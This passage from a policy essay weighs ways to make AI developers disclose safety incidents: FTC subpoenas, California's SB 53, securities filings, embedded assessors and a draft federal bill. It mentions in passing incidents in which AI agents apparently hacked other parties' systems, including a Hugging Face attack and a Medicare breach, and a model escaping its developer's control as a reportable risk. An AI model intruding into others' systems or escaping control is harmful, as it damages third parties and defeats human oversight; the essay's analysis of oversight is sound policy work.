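If public anger leads officials to investigate, people can influence a developer without cancelling a subscription. This matters most for third parties, who have none to cancel. Public opinion would support such investigations. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* cites a poll in which 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, and eight in ten considered it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control.

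The dates only partly support this idea. California, New York and the European Union had all passed their laws before the summer's incidents. The FTC's investigation had also begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, according to *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026). Later revelations may have led to the subpoenas, but they can't have started the investigation.

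Bonta, Hawley and the Australian parliament acted after the incidents became public, but they might have done so without any outcry, since investigating computer intrusions is a normal part of an attorney general's job. Pressure for new laws is easier to connect with the incidents. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups cited the incidents and recent whistleblower accounts when they asked the Senate for binding safety standards and mandatory independent audits. Two days earlier, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) had described a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and override state laws. Congress then left for the midterm elections without passing a federal AI law.

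OpenAI's request to toughen SB 53 looks like the clearest response to public pressure, because the company had lobbied against the law a year earlier. It made the request 18 days after Hugging Face's chief executive called for mandatory disclosure of hacks by AI agents. But a stricter law could also slow OpenAI's smaller competitors, and asking for one commits the company to little unless legislators act.

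Official attention can also discourage disclosure. The FTC sent its first demands to OpenAI and Anthropic, which had published more incidents than most of their rivals. It had good reason to start with them, since those incidents included intrusions into other people's systems. Another developer might still conclude that publishing incidents attracts subpoenas, which would raise D. Regulators could reduce that risk by asking the same questions of companies that publish less.

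### Securities filings and stock listings

Companies listed on a stock market already have to tell investors about important risks and events. A study in *Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence* searched the securities filings of 21 listed companies for 307 recorded AI incidents at those companies. Seven appeared in the filings, which leaves 97.7% undisclosed. The study gives a range of 92.5% to 99% for the undisclosed share and cautions that nondisclosure does not prove concealment.

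The caution is justified. American companies have to disclose material facts, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important, and a chatbot's offensive answer can upset many people without changing what a large company is worth. Most of these incidents were also probably public already, since somebody had recorded them, so leaving them out of a filing hid little. The study is better evidence that filings are a poor source of information about AI incidents than that the 21 companies were covering them up. It also could not include incidents that nobody outside a company recorded.

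*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) analysed more than 30,000 annual filings from over 7,000 listed companies and found that the share mentioning AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024. Many of the passages were generic or gave little detail about what the company was doing to reduce the risk. A warning that AI "may malfunction" gives investors almost no information if the AI has already malfunctioned. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) penalised Facebook for describing a problem that had already occurred as only a possibility.

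A stock listing would help expose unsafe practices at OpenAI or Anthropic in some cases. Shareholders' lawyers and short sellers would examine the company's statements, and executives would have to sign off on regular reports. Staff who reported suspected securities fraud would gain federal protection against retaliation. The SEC also pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. The prospect of an award could make a well-paid engineer more willing to risk her career, as long as the concealed practice matters to investors.

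Many incidents, probably including the Medicare breach, won't meet that test, and an incident has to be bigger to affect a larger company's share price. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes defining material AI incidents and extending to them a rule that, since 2023, has required listed companies to report a material cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material. A definition that counted harm to third parties as well as lost revenue would make the rule more useful to them, but it would take the SEC some way from its job of protecting investors.

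### Assessors inside the company

Someone working inside a company can watch decisions as people make them, while an investigator who arrives after a scandal relies on the records the company kept. On 12 September, Dario Amodei proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies let outside evaluators work within them, and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment.

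Embedded assessors could raise p more than almost any other measure, because they might see incident logs, skipped tests and arguments about release dates. But if they can see everything and publish nothing, they only make discovery more likely inside the company, and backlash requires the public to find out. The company can also end a voluntary arrangement when it becomes uncomfortable.

Anthropic has drafted a federal bill that would require outside evaluation of AI developers. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and assess each developer periodically. Developers could pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Arthur Andersen's clients also paid for their own audits, and an auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to please its client even when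 its fee is fixed.

Under the draft, evaluators would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report an imminent risk to the department, but only if it came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The department could then ask a federal judge to halt a model that threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. An evaluator who found something like the Medicare breach would probably not have to report it. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) adds that developers would also have to report major safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. The draft would override some state laws on incident reporting, so it could weaken some existing duties.

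### The case against heavy duties

OpenAI has said that stronger security for testing and training its models caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, said requirements for such security could become a "moat" protecting large companies from new competitors, but also thought the protections might be necessary.

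This objection is stronger against compulsory monitoring than against compulsory reporting. California's incident form covers the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model. A company that already has this information could complete the form within hours. The main expense is finding the incidents, and SB 53 does not yet require the kind of monitoring OpenAI proposed.

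Security is a more serious concern. A report may describe an unrepaired weakness, and a government office holding many such reports would be an attractive target for hackers. Officials can also mishandle reports, as when OpenAI's notice to Services Australia sat in an inbox for almost 36 hours. California limits who can read developers' reports on internal use and lets companies remove sensitive details from what they publish. Officials also rarely need the technical details on the first day, when they mainly need to know whom to warn.

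Reporting duties can also discourage companies from looking for problems, as in the models of mandatory disclosure. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, usually every three months, so a developer that carried out fewer assessments would have less to report. The act limits this by requiring each company to publish how it assesses such risks and fining it for breaking its published rules, but the company writes those rules and can choose modest ones.

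A legal duty to monitor would address this more directly, because a company could break the law by failing to check. Officials would have to specify which logs to check and how often, and someone would have to confirm that the company had done so. Combined with a safe harbour for incidents that a company finds and reports quickly, the duty would make checking less risky than not checking. Without the duty, a developer that reviews 481 million transcripts may find four incidents to explain to regulators, while a rival that reviews none has nothing to report.
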